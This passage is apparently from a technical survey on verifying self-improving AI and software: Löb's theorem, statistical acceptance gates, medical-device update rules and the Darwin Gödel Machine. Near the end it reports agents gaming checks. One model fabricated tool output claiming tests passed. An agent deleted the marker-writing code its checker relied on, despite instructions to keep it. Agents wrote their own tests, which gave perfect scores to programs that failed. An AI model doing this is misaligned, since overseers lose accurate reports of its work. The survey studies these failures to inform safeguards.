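The fidelity proofs are about which other proofs exist. An agent choosing its successor needs to prove something about the world, such as that the successor's actions will be safe. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this much harder.

Let T be a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T has a proof of φ". One might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every φ, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ itself. The argument uses a self-referential sentence L, which T proves equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ":

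1. By construction, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can reason about how proofs combine, so it also proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. Checking a proof is mechanical, and T can describe the check, so T proves □L → □□L.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □L → □φ.
5. With the assumption □φ → φ, this becomes □L → φ.
6. That formula is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. It can therefore prove □L, and step 5 gives φ.

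T can thus prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can prove φ itself. If T proved this conditional for every φ, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. When φ is 0 = 1, the theorem reduces to Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Suppose that an agent reasons in T and considers building a successor that takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. From the successor's code, the agent can prove "if the successor takes action a, then □(a is safe)". To conclude that a is safe, the agent also needs □(a is safe) → (a is safe), which T proves only for actions that T can prove safe anyway. The agent can't check every action in advance, because a more capable successor will find actions that the agent hasn't thought of. If the agent had the successor's proof, it could check the proof and conclude that a is safe.

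Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, list two partial solutions. One is a descending series of systems in which T₁₀₀ can certify T₉₉, T₉₉ can certify T₉₈, and so on. Each successor has to reason in a weaker system than its parent, and the series eventually ends.

The other solution, *model polymorphism*, avoids the descent by assuming that certain very large infinite sets exist. Their sizes are called inaccessible cardinals, and the usual axioms of set theory can't prove that there are any. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The update mechanism demands a proof of this statement for every t:

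If there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

The current version can rely on a proof that assumes t such cardinals only if it assumes t + 1. It can then conclude that v is safe for t updates. The current version is therefore safe for t + 1 updates, counting the one that installs v. This statement has the same form as the one required of v, so the requirement can stay the same from version to version. The approach depends on the assumption that nests of every finite size exist.

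Fallenstein and Kumar implemented this reasoning in HOL4. Their software takes a statement φ and proves "if φ has a proof, then φ", given the assumption about cardinals.

### The suggester and the verifier

Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to test the idea on an agent in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy other robots. The agent consists of two programs. The *suggester*, which is complex and untrusted, outputs a command and a proof that the command is no worse than a default. The *verifier* is small and checks the proof. The agent carries out the command if the proof is valid, and the default otherwise. The battery controller has the same structure, with its trusted solver supplying the default.

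A command can also replace the agent with a successor of the same design. A proof about that command has to cover everything the successor's verifier will later approve, and Löb's theorem applies to such a proof.

By January 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal model of Botworld, the design of the agent and part of a proof that the design is correct. The library for model polymorphism and Candle, the verified theorem prover they planned to use, were unfinished. They had not built a self-improving agent, and they estimated that building one would take 4 more person-years, in addition to the more than 25 that had already gone into the underlying tools. One difficulty was that every proof from the suggester had to include its own copy of Botworld's definition, the agent's goals and the machinery for model polymorphism. Language models have since made proofs much easier to write, so the estimate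 is probably too high now, but the assumption about cardinals is still needed.

### One formal system, fixed at the start

Chlipala proposes a self-improving compiler as a test case for safe self-improvement. A verified compiler comes with a theorem that the program it outputs behaves the same way as its source. A compiler is also a program, so the theorem covers the compiler compiling itself. By induction, it stays correct through any number of rounds of self-compilation. CakeML already compiles itself, but CompCert can't, because it compiles C and is written in Rocq's own language. Chlipala's challenge is to build a verified compiler that also searches large numbers of alternative programs in parallel for better code.

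When a reader raised Löb's theorem, Chlipala replied that the designers can fix one formal system at the start, including the algorithm that checks proofs. Each new version then comes with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists, so nobody has to adopt a new formal system or prove one consistent.

Gating works if the original checker examines every change. Suppose version 2 of a program proposes a new sorting routine, with a proof in the theory T that it sorts correctly. The original checker verifies the proof and installs the routine. It never has to prove that T's theorems are true, which the designers chose to assume before the system started running. Version 2 can be far more capable than the designers without affecting the argument, because it only proposes changes.

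Accepting a proof that a proof exists, as SWITCH does, requires slightly more trust. The designers must believe that whenever T proves that a formula has a proof, the formula does have one. By Löb's theorem, T can't prove this in general, but anyone who believes T's theorems about arithmetic already accepts it. Milawa has a built-in rule for this step, which Davis and Myreen justified in HOL4 rather than in Milawa's own logic.

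The obstacle returns if version 2 may install any routine its own prover certifies and version 1 must first prove that all those routines will sort correctly. Version 1 can prove that each routine will have a proof of correctness in T, but not that each will be correct. Keeping T the same for both versions doesn't help, because Löb's theorem applies to exactly that case.

The designers can avoid this problem by requiring version 1 to prove only that every later routine will have a proof in T. People who trust T can then conclude that every routine will be correct. Chlipala's reply therefore works for a gate whose acceptance rule people set in advance, which covers compilers and most other software. It doesn't help an agent that must derive the safety of its successors from its own axioms, as the Botworld agent was meant to. It also doesn't help when a successor needs a stronger logic than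 T, because some changes that the stronger logic could justify have no proof in T.

Even where one fixed system suffices, the theorem may cover too little. Chlipala gives the example of a compiler that runs as a shared service for many users. Each source program has many correct translations, and a compiler could choose among them in a way that reveals one user's confidential code to another, even though every output is correct. Chlipala suggests requiring each run to follow one deterministic behaviour, chosen without using anything secret. Compilation time can also leak information, so the specification has to restrict it too.

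### svenvs

A recent project tries to put the whole arrangement into practice. emberian, in *svenvs*, uses Candle, which now works, as the gate for an untrusted program that can propose changes to its own policy, its tools and even the proof checker. The results so far differ a good deal in how far they have got:

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| A program adds a proved rule to its own toolkit and uses it | Run on Candle |
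| Two small control programs improve their own policies | Run on Candle |
| The system replaces its proof kernel or compiler while running | Proved safe under stated conditions, never run |
| The kernel certifies a successor with a stronger logic | Depends on an assumption not yet proved |

A theorem guarantees that code running inside Candle can't alter Candle's kernel. To replace the kernel, a separate host program would have to recompile it, load the new version into memory and resume the work. emberian has proved each of these steps safe but has not built the host program.

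Löb's theorem does not block a faster kernel with the same logic, for the same reason that Milawa could install Level 11. It does affect a kernel with a stronger logic, and for that case emberian relies on an assumption named `loeb_reflection`. emberian expects to prove it from Fallenstein and Kumar's assumption about cardinals, but so far the computation has needed too much processing time and memory.

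The safety property in svenvs is that the operator can always return the system to a state called "home". The program may rewrite its own recovery mechanism, but the gate rejects any rewrite that would prevent recovery or delay it past a deadline. Milawa's fidelity condition allows a replacement checker that rejects everything. A requirement like the one in svenvs could protect against this if "home" includes a working checker. The definition of "home" is the only part the program can't change, so an error in it would survive every later improvement.

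## Statistical tests in place of proofs: the Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine can't prove from stored data alone that retraining a neural network will help on new data. A gate can instead score the change on a sample. A sample can mislead, so the gate has to limit how often it errs, and the standard way to do this is a significance test. At the 5% level, a valid test accepts a useless change at most 5% of the time.

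That limit applies to a single test, but a self-improving system may run thousands. Suppose the proposer submits 40 changes that make no difference, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that the gate rejects all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that it wrongly accepts at least one is about 87%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that limits the error over the whole series of tests. The gate replaces the Gödel machine's proof with good evidence that the candidate scores higher than the incumbent on a stated measure.

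### An error budget for the whole series

The designers first choose δ, the total probability of wrong acceptance that they will tolerate over the system's lifetime, for example 5%. This is the *error budget*. Each change then goes through five steps:

1. Propose. The proposer creates candidates by any method and may compare them on development data.
2. Freeze. The gate fixes the exact candidate and incumbent, the score, the source of the test data and the test itself.
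3. Reserve. The gate sets aside part of the budget, α_k, for attempt number k, and records this before it sees any test data.
4. Test. The gate runs both versions on the same freshly drawn examples and notes the difference in score on each one. Pairing the scores in this way removes the noise that would arise if one version happened to get harder examples.
5. Commit or keep. If the evidence passes at level α_k, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise nothing changes. The gate has spent α_k in either case.

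One way to divide the budget is α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n levels sum to δ × [1 − 1/(n + 1)], which is always less than δ. Designers who know there will be exactly 40 tests can instead give each one 5%/40 = 0.125%, which is more lenient from the sixth test onwards.

Let U(s) be the average score of version s over the chosen distribution of examples. A wrong acceptance is the adoption of a candidate whose U is no higher than the incumbent's, so a change that makes no difference counts as an error just as a harmful one does. The main theorem is:

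P(the gate ever makes a wrong acceptance) ≤ δ

The proof uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let W_k be a wrong acceptance at attempt k. If the candidate is a real improvement, W_k cannot happen. If it isn't, the test accepts it with probability at most α_k, whatever happened earlier. Hence P(W_k) ≤ α_k, and

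P(W₁ or W₂ or W₃ …) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The attempts don't have to be independent, which matters because the proposer learns from every result and builds on every accepted change. If the scoring function stays the same and the system changes only through the gate, then with probability at least 1 − δ, U never falls.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The test data come from a random draw made after the freeze, so the proposer could not tailor the candidate to them.
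- The test really has the error rate it is supposed to have for data of this kind.
- Failed and interrupted attempts use up budget, and restarting the system does not reset the count.
- Candidates cannot alter the scoring program, the test data, the gate or the record of the budget.
- The version that the system installs is exactly the version that the gate tested.

The test examples also have to come from the distribution the system will face in use. A new classifier that beats the old one on this year's photographs may do worse than it on next year's, and managing the budget carefully will not reveal that.

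The gate can also easily certify the wrong thing. Suppose the proposer lowers the learning rate, trains a new network and shows that it classifies more images correctly. This test certifies the new network but not the lower learning rate, because another training run with a different random start might turn out worse. To certify the learning rate, the gate would have to compare many pairs of complete training runs, one at each rate, and count each pair as a single observation.

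### A test that the gate can inspect at any time

An ordinary significance test requires a sample size chosen in advance. If a gate checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks significant, a useless candidate gets many chances to pass. Wu and colleagues avoid this with an *anytime-valid* test, whose error rate stays controlled no matter how often the gate checks the result.

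The test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the candidate will beat the incumbent. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the differences in score on successive examples, each between −1 and 1. If the gate bets a fraction λ of its money each time, then after n examples it has

(1 + λX₁) × (1 + λX₂) × … × (1 + λXₙ)

The gate accepts the candidate if this amount ever reaches 1/α. At the 5% level, the target is 20.

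If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, so the gate's expected money never exceeds 1, whatever rule it uses for stopping. Let p be the probability that the gate's money ever reaches the target for such a candidate. A gate that stops on reaching the target holds at least 1/α with probability p, so its expected money is at least p/α. That can't exceed 1, so p is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality.

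Suppose λ is 0.2 and every example is a clear win or loss, so that X is 1 or −1. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. Reaching 20 takes 17 wins in a row. At the tenth attempt under the schedule above, the target is 2,200, which takes 43 wins in a row.

The choice of λ affects which improvements the gate can detect. With λ at 0.2, one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.96, so a candidate that wins only slightly more often than it loses will usually lose money. The money tends to grow only if the average gain exceeds about 0.1. With smaller bets, the gate can detect smaller gains but takes longer. The gate can also split its initial stake among several values of λ and add up the results, provided it fixes the split beforehand. Picking the most successful λ afterwards would make the test invalid.

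### How much data a small gain needs

Wu and colleagues also give a formula for a simpler test with a sample size fixed in advance. Let μ be the true gain and β the chance of missing it. The test accepts the candidate with probability at least 1 − β if the number of pairs n satisfies

n > (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β)]²

For a classifier, a gain of μ = 0.02 means two more correct answers per hundred. To have a 90% chance of detecting it (β = 0.1), the first attempt, with α = 0.025, would need n = 5,000 × (1.921 + 1.517)², or about 59,000 pairs. Here 5,000 is 2/μ², 1.921 is √ln(1/α), and 1.517 is √ln(1/β). At the tenth attempt, α is 0.05/110, which raises √ln(1/α) to 2.774 and n to about 92,000. The ten attempts together would need about 805,000 fresh pairs.

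The number of pairs required grows only logarithmically with the number of attempts, so even the hundredth attempt needs only about 126,000. The size of the gain matters far more. Halving it to 0.01 quadruples the requirement to about 236,000 pairs at the first attempt, which is awkward because improvements usually get smaller as a system gets better.

These sample sizes are sufficient, but other tests may need fewer examples. The formula allows for versions that disagree on almost every example, but an updated classifier usually agrees with its predecessor. An exact test can use only the examples where exactly one version is right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 examples, only the candidate is right on 30 and only the incumbent is right on 10, which is also a gain of 0.02. If neither version were better, the chance of a split at least this favourable to the candidate would be about 0.11%. The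 candidate would pass at the first attempt, where the significance level is 2.5%, but not at the tenth.

### Experiments with the gate

In 2026 Wu and colleagues revised the paper and added experiments. One concerns a numerical method that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. The proposer changes the number of intervals, and the score is the share of 36 problems that the method solves within a set tolerance. Because the full results are known, the experimenters can identify every wrong acceptance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. Every gate first screened each candidate on eight examples, except the gate that rejects everything. The table gives the results for the looser of two tolerances.

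| Gate | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Final success rate | Pairs used per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Proper testing clearly beat screening alone, though it used about nine times as much data. But separate 5% tests, with no overall budget, did as well with slightly less data. In every run where screening went wrong, it had accepted at least one change that lowered the success rate. A test comes close to its 5% limit only when the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, so it seldom accepts one that is clearly worse. At the stricter tolerance, even screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the other two testing gates, with less than a third of the data the Statistical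 Gödel Machine used.

A second set of simulations shows a possible drawback of the budget. About a quarter of the candidates brought a strong gain, 20% a gain of 0.05, 30% no gain, and the rest a loss of 0.10. The gate could use at most 512 pairs per test.

| Strong gain | Gate | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Useful changes accepted per run | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Separate 5% tests | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
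| 0.25 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | Separate 5% tests | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

With strong gains of only 0.10, the system lost about three-quarters of its useful changes because of the budget. The budget's benefit was mostly to block changes that would not have affected the score. Under separate tests, the system accepted a harmful change in only one run in 2,000 in each of these settings.

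The separate tests made far fewer errors than the 87% calculation might suggest. Only 30% of the candidates were useless, and fewer than a third of those passed screening, so an average run tested fewer than four useless candidates. The betting test was also cautious and wrongly accepted only about 1% of them.

The gate missed some improvements because of the particular test it used rather than the budget. At the tenth attempt, the betting test had a 4.6% chance of accepting a gain of 0.10. The best possible test with the same level and 512 pairs would have had a 14.6% chance. That is still low, so a gate with a strict budget needs more data as well as a better test.

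The third experiment used a real neural network, an image classifier trained on photographs in 100 categories (ImageNet-100). In each of two rounds, the proposer trained three copies of the incumbent at different learning rates and submitted the copy that did best on development data. The gate then drew 25,000 images at random from a pool set aside for testing.

In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the gate accepted the candidate. In the second round, the new candidate was 0.43 points better on the development data, but only it was right on 401 test draws and only the incumbent on 405, so the gate rejected it. A final check on 12,804 other images supported both decisions. The accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected candidate would have added only 0.04 points.

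Each test took about half a minute, compared with more than an hour of training per round. But the gain in the first round was so large that almost any test would have detected it, and Wu and colleagues note that a plain 5% test would also have rejected the second candidate. Two decisions are too few to show whether the error rate is right over a long series. The certificate also applies only to the pool of test images. Drawing from the same pool again is valid for comparing accuracy on that pool, but over many rounds the proposer could learn what does well on those particular images.

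The revision no longer counts several earlier results as certified improvements. In one earlier run, the system adopted a change at round 21. When Wu and colleagues recalculated the evidence for that change, assuming it came from 10 or 12 pairs, the lower bound on the gain was below zero.

The experiments therefore support testing on fresh data, but they don't show that a lifetime budget gives better results than separate tests. The case for the budget rests on the theorem, because the budget protects against a proposer that submits thousands of useless candidates, and no simulation included one. Harmless errors may also matter more than the simulations suggest, since a change that doesn't affect the score can still affect something the score doesn't measure.

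### Bio-creep in medical software

Some gates accept a candidate that is slightly worse than the incumbent, for example because it is cheaper or simpler. Drug regulators do this with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If each new drug is compared only with the one before it, quality can decline step by step, which statisticians call *bio-creep*. The rule that lets each change slow a program by 1% has the same problem.

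In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They measured sensitivity (the share of patients with a disease whom the software correctly identifies) and specificity (the share without it whom the software correctly clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one rose.

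Two acceptable updates can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose sensitivity and specificity both start at 0.79. The first update lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125. The second lowers specificity by 0.025 and raises sensitivity by 0.0125. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures to 0.7775.

Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that kept submitting updates like these. Sensitivity and specificity fell from about 0.79 to about 0.72 under a rule that compared each update only with the current version. They stayed near 0.78 under a rule that compared each update with every version approved so far. In the example above, this rule would reject the second update because it is worse than the original on both measures.

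Comparing updates only with the original version also worked in that simulation, but it did badly in one where the software first improved and then fluctuated. Both measures rose from 0.70 to 0.75 under this rule, compared with 0.80 under the rules with stricter comparisons. The rule that compared updates with the current version did slightly better than any other in that second simulation. It also did better than the stricter rules when every update was a large improvement, because it approved them sooner. The best rule therefore depends on the proposer, which the gate's designers can't control.

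The gate of Wu and colleagues avoids bio-creep by requiring each version to score strictly higher than the one before it on a single measure, so the latest version must also score higher than the first. But a single score can rise even when one of its components gets worse. If the score is the average of sensitivity and specificity, a large enough rise in specificity can offset a fall in sensitivity that doctors would not accept.

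Feng and colleagues also used an error budget, which in their simulations allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. Once a test left the window, its share of the budget became available again. A budget for the system's whole lifetime would make approvals harder and harder to get, a problem that statisticians call *alpha-death*. With a window, though, errors can still accumulate, and over 150 steps the rule allows about two bad approvals. Another version of the rule returns part of the budget whenever the software proves to be a real improvement. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic rule handles the updates in between.

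All these guarantees assume that the patient population stays much the same. In one simulation, the candidates were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times, and the gate approved some of them at those times. With the gate, average sensitivity and specificity were about 0.69, compared with 0.71 for software that never changed. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for rules that still control errors when the population shifts.

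### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve significant changes to medical devices, which is a slow process for software that could improve every month. According to *AEGIS*, the agency had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, but manufacturers generally keep the software unchanged once it is on the market.

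In 2019 the FDA proposed to approve some changes before anyone makes them, and Congress gave this approach a legal basis in 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patients or supporting another model of scanner.
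- The modification protocol fixes the data, the tests and the criteria that each change must meet.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The FDA asks for the same information in the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided each one passes the agreed tests.

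The plan is thus a promotion rule that an outside body has approved. The manufacturer can't relax it alone, because a change to the plan generally needs a new review. But the manufacturer proposes the changes, runs the tests and keeps the records itself. Candidates can't alter the gate in Wu and colleagues' arrangement, whereas the main protection against a manufacturer bypassing its plan is the law. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

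A plan covers only what the manufacturer foresaw. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes, all within the device's intended use. It will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on such updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan is still not blanket permission for a device to learn by itself. A proposed reform of EU law would introduce similar plans, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often can't predict what they will want to change. The same objection applies to a self-improving system, since its best changes may be ones that nobody listed.

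*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, from CT scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required it to meet the same minimum standards as version 1 and to score no more than 10 percentage points below version 1 in either sensitivity or specificity.

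Both versions analysed the scans of the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, so version 2 easily met the criteria. But the rise in sensitivity came from three more correct diagnoses among the 83 patients with the disease, and the difference was not statistically significant. A gate that required a statistically significant improvement would have kept version 1.

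A margin of 10 points would leave a lot of room for bio-creep if each version had to match only the one before it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say the framework compares new versions with the originally authorised one. This prevents unlimited decline, but later versions could still lose whatever version 2 had gained. The company had also used the 300 patients to validate version 1. If it uses them again for later versions, its developers will have seen more and more results from the same test.

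### The Two-Gate rule

A gate can safely reuse test data if it limits which kinds of candidate are eligible. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes accepting a candidate only if it beats the incumbent by a margin on a validation set and belongs to a family of models with limited *capacity*.

Capacity here means how flexible a family of models is. A common measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can separate three suitably placed points in every combination, but never four. A family with very large capacity can fit random noise in the validation set, so a good score there means little.

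If the capacity is at most K and the validation set has n examples, then with high probability the validation error of every model in the family is within some ε of its true error. The gate accepts a candidate only if

validation error of candidate ≤ validation error of incumbent − (2ε + τ)

where τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The candidate's true error is at most ε above its validation error, and the incumbent's true error is at most ε below its own. These two allowances use up the 2ε, so the true error must have fallen by at least τ.

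The guarantee holds for any number of candidates because the bound covers the whole family at once, so the gate doesn't have to divide an error budget among attempts or collect fresh data for each one. The gate must fix the family and the thresholds before anyone looks at the validation set. It can also accept only a limited number of changes. For example, if the true error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

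The drawback is the size of ε, which is roughly proportional to √[(K + ln(1/δ))/n], where δ is the chance that the bound fails. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a family with a capacity of K = 1,000 needs about n = 10 million validation examples to bring ε down to 0.01. Standard capacity bounds for neural networks grow faster than the number of parameters, which often runs into the millions or billions. For such networks, testing each attempt on fresh data is usually more practical, because the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the size of the model.

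Wang and colleagues tested the Two-Gate rule on small models whose complexity grew step by step. The models it chose had an error of 0.350 on new data, compared with 0.409 under a rule that accepted any increase in complexity that didn't raise training error. They had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so 0.350 is about as low an error as any model could be expected to reach.

This comparison was easy to win because the competing rule never used validation data. It is also weak evidence about the capacity limit. The limit was 31, and the most complex candidates were polynomials of degree 30, which have a VC dimension of 31 if there is a single input. In that case the limit would never have excluded a candidate, and every rejection would have come from the margin.

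Large neural networks often perform well on new data despite having far more capacity than such bounds allow. Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized model may be fine, but that the risk builds up when a system enlarges itself hundreds of times. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because it used small polynomial models rather than neural networks.

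## Benchmark scores as a gate: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Statistical Gödel Machine draws fresh test data for every decision. Most self-improving programs built so far use a less demanding test. They run each new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and favour the versions that score higher. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example, a system that improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. The system changes only the Python code around the language model, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

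The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Every later agent descends from it, and an archive keeps all the agents that work. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a parent. The program picks an agent from the archive at random, with odds that favour high scorers and agents with few offspring.
2. Edit. A second model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
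3. Evaluate. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks in a sandbox with a time limit. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the more expensive of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to another 140.
4. Admit. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The odds of becoming a parent are proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine children, the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

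In terms of the induction, the admission rule preserves only the property "can still edit code", which about half of the new agents had. The rule deliberately doesn't require a higher score. The score affects which agents become parents and which one the researchers pick at the end. Twice on the way to the best agent, a change lowered the score, and later changes more than made up for it. A gate that required a gain at every step would have rejected those two changes, and with them the line that led to the best agent.

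After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. It solved 38% of the tasks in Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The table compares these results with those of three restricted versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
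| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The controls suggest that both the archive and the self-editing helped. But the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the last two versions in the table cost about $10,000 each, so spending was not equal across the comparison.

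The Polyglot figure comes from 50 tasks. The same agent solved only 30.7% of the whole benchmark, whereas the first agent scored almost the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents, so without a fresh test, part of the apparent gain was probably luck. For reasons like this, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends separating real gains from artefacts of the improvement process.

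Much of the gain was real, though. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which it had never seen. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code raised its SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini transferred less well, beating the initial agent by only about one percentage point with either of two Claude models.

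These results date from 2025, and both the models and the search methods have since changed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, because an agent's own score predicted this poorly. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that can also rewrite its own self-modification procedure and that works on tasks such as grading mathematical proofs. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report results on DeepSWE, a newer and harder coding benchmark. With a simple standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 68.8% of held-out tasks at its low reasoning setting and 83.0% at its high one. Evolved code around the model raised these figures to 82.1% and 85.7%, so it still helped, but much less when the model did more reasoning.

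### The agent that removed the markers

A benchmark score is a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. The proxy score can rise while the true objective falls, and a later section covers the proof. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of runs in which agents optimised code, and treats this divergence as a central failure of self-improving systems. The same failure occurred in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

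When its input had grown very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool command and its result instead of running the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this. The agent's code wrote markers into its log each time the agent actually used a tool. A separate program searched for those markers in the text the model had written, where they could only be imitations. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn two points on each. It earned the first point if the checker found no imitated markers, and the second if, in addition, every call to the model involved real tool use.

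Agent 96 averaged 1.67 points, and Zhang and colleagues regard its improvement as genuine. Agent 114 got the full 2.0 after only two changes to the first agent. One of those changes deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and recorded the same information in a different format. The checker found no markers and awarded full points, although the model was still making up tool use. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", but the gate fails whether or not the change was meant to deceive the checker.

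The preservation premise failed. Agent 114 went through the same scoring as every other agent, so the no-bypass premise held, but it received top marks even though it lacked the property being tested. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't. But hiding the checker did not protect the markers, which the candidate's own code produced. The trusted base therefore included code that the proposer could edit.

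Ganesan's rule is that anything an agent could use to alter its own grade belongs in the kernel. That rule would have put the log of tool calls there, where the agent could not alter it. The environment that executes the commands could keep the log. A checker would still have to recognise a made-up command in free text, but the agent could no longer erase the record of which commands actually ran.

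### Agents that write their own tests

Agent 114 controlled one input to its check, but the agents in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) controlled the whole test. Each agent wrote a program to play an Atari game, along with tests to score that program from 0 to 1, and revised both over ten rounds. A separate evaluation, hidden from the agents, measured how well the program played.

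OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect score on its own tests in all five games. The table shows its real results.

| Game | GPT-5.5's program | Random play | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
| Seaquest | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

Six of the seven models finished with a score of −21 in Pong, which means losing every point, yet they scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on their own tests. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because an agent that misunderstands the game is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in both its program and its tests.

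Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and β the chance that it accepts one that is worse. The gate accepts harmless candidates with probability 1 − α and harmful ones with probability β. Let D be the largest difference that any observable event can show between the two cases. Acceptance is one such event, so (1 − α) − β is at most D, which gives

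α + β ≥ 1 − D

If harmful and harmless candidates look nearly alike in the agent's own tests, so that D is 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 90%, and at least one of them is 45% or more.

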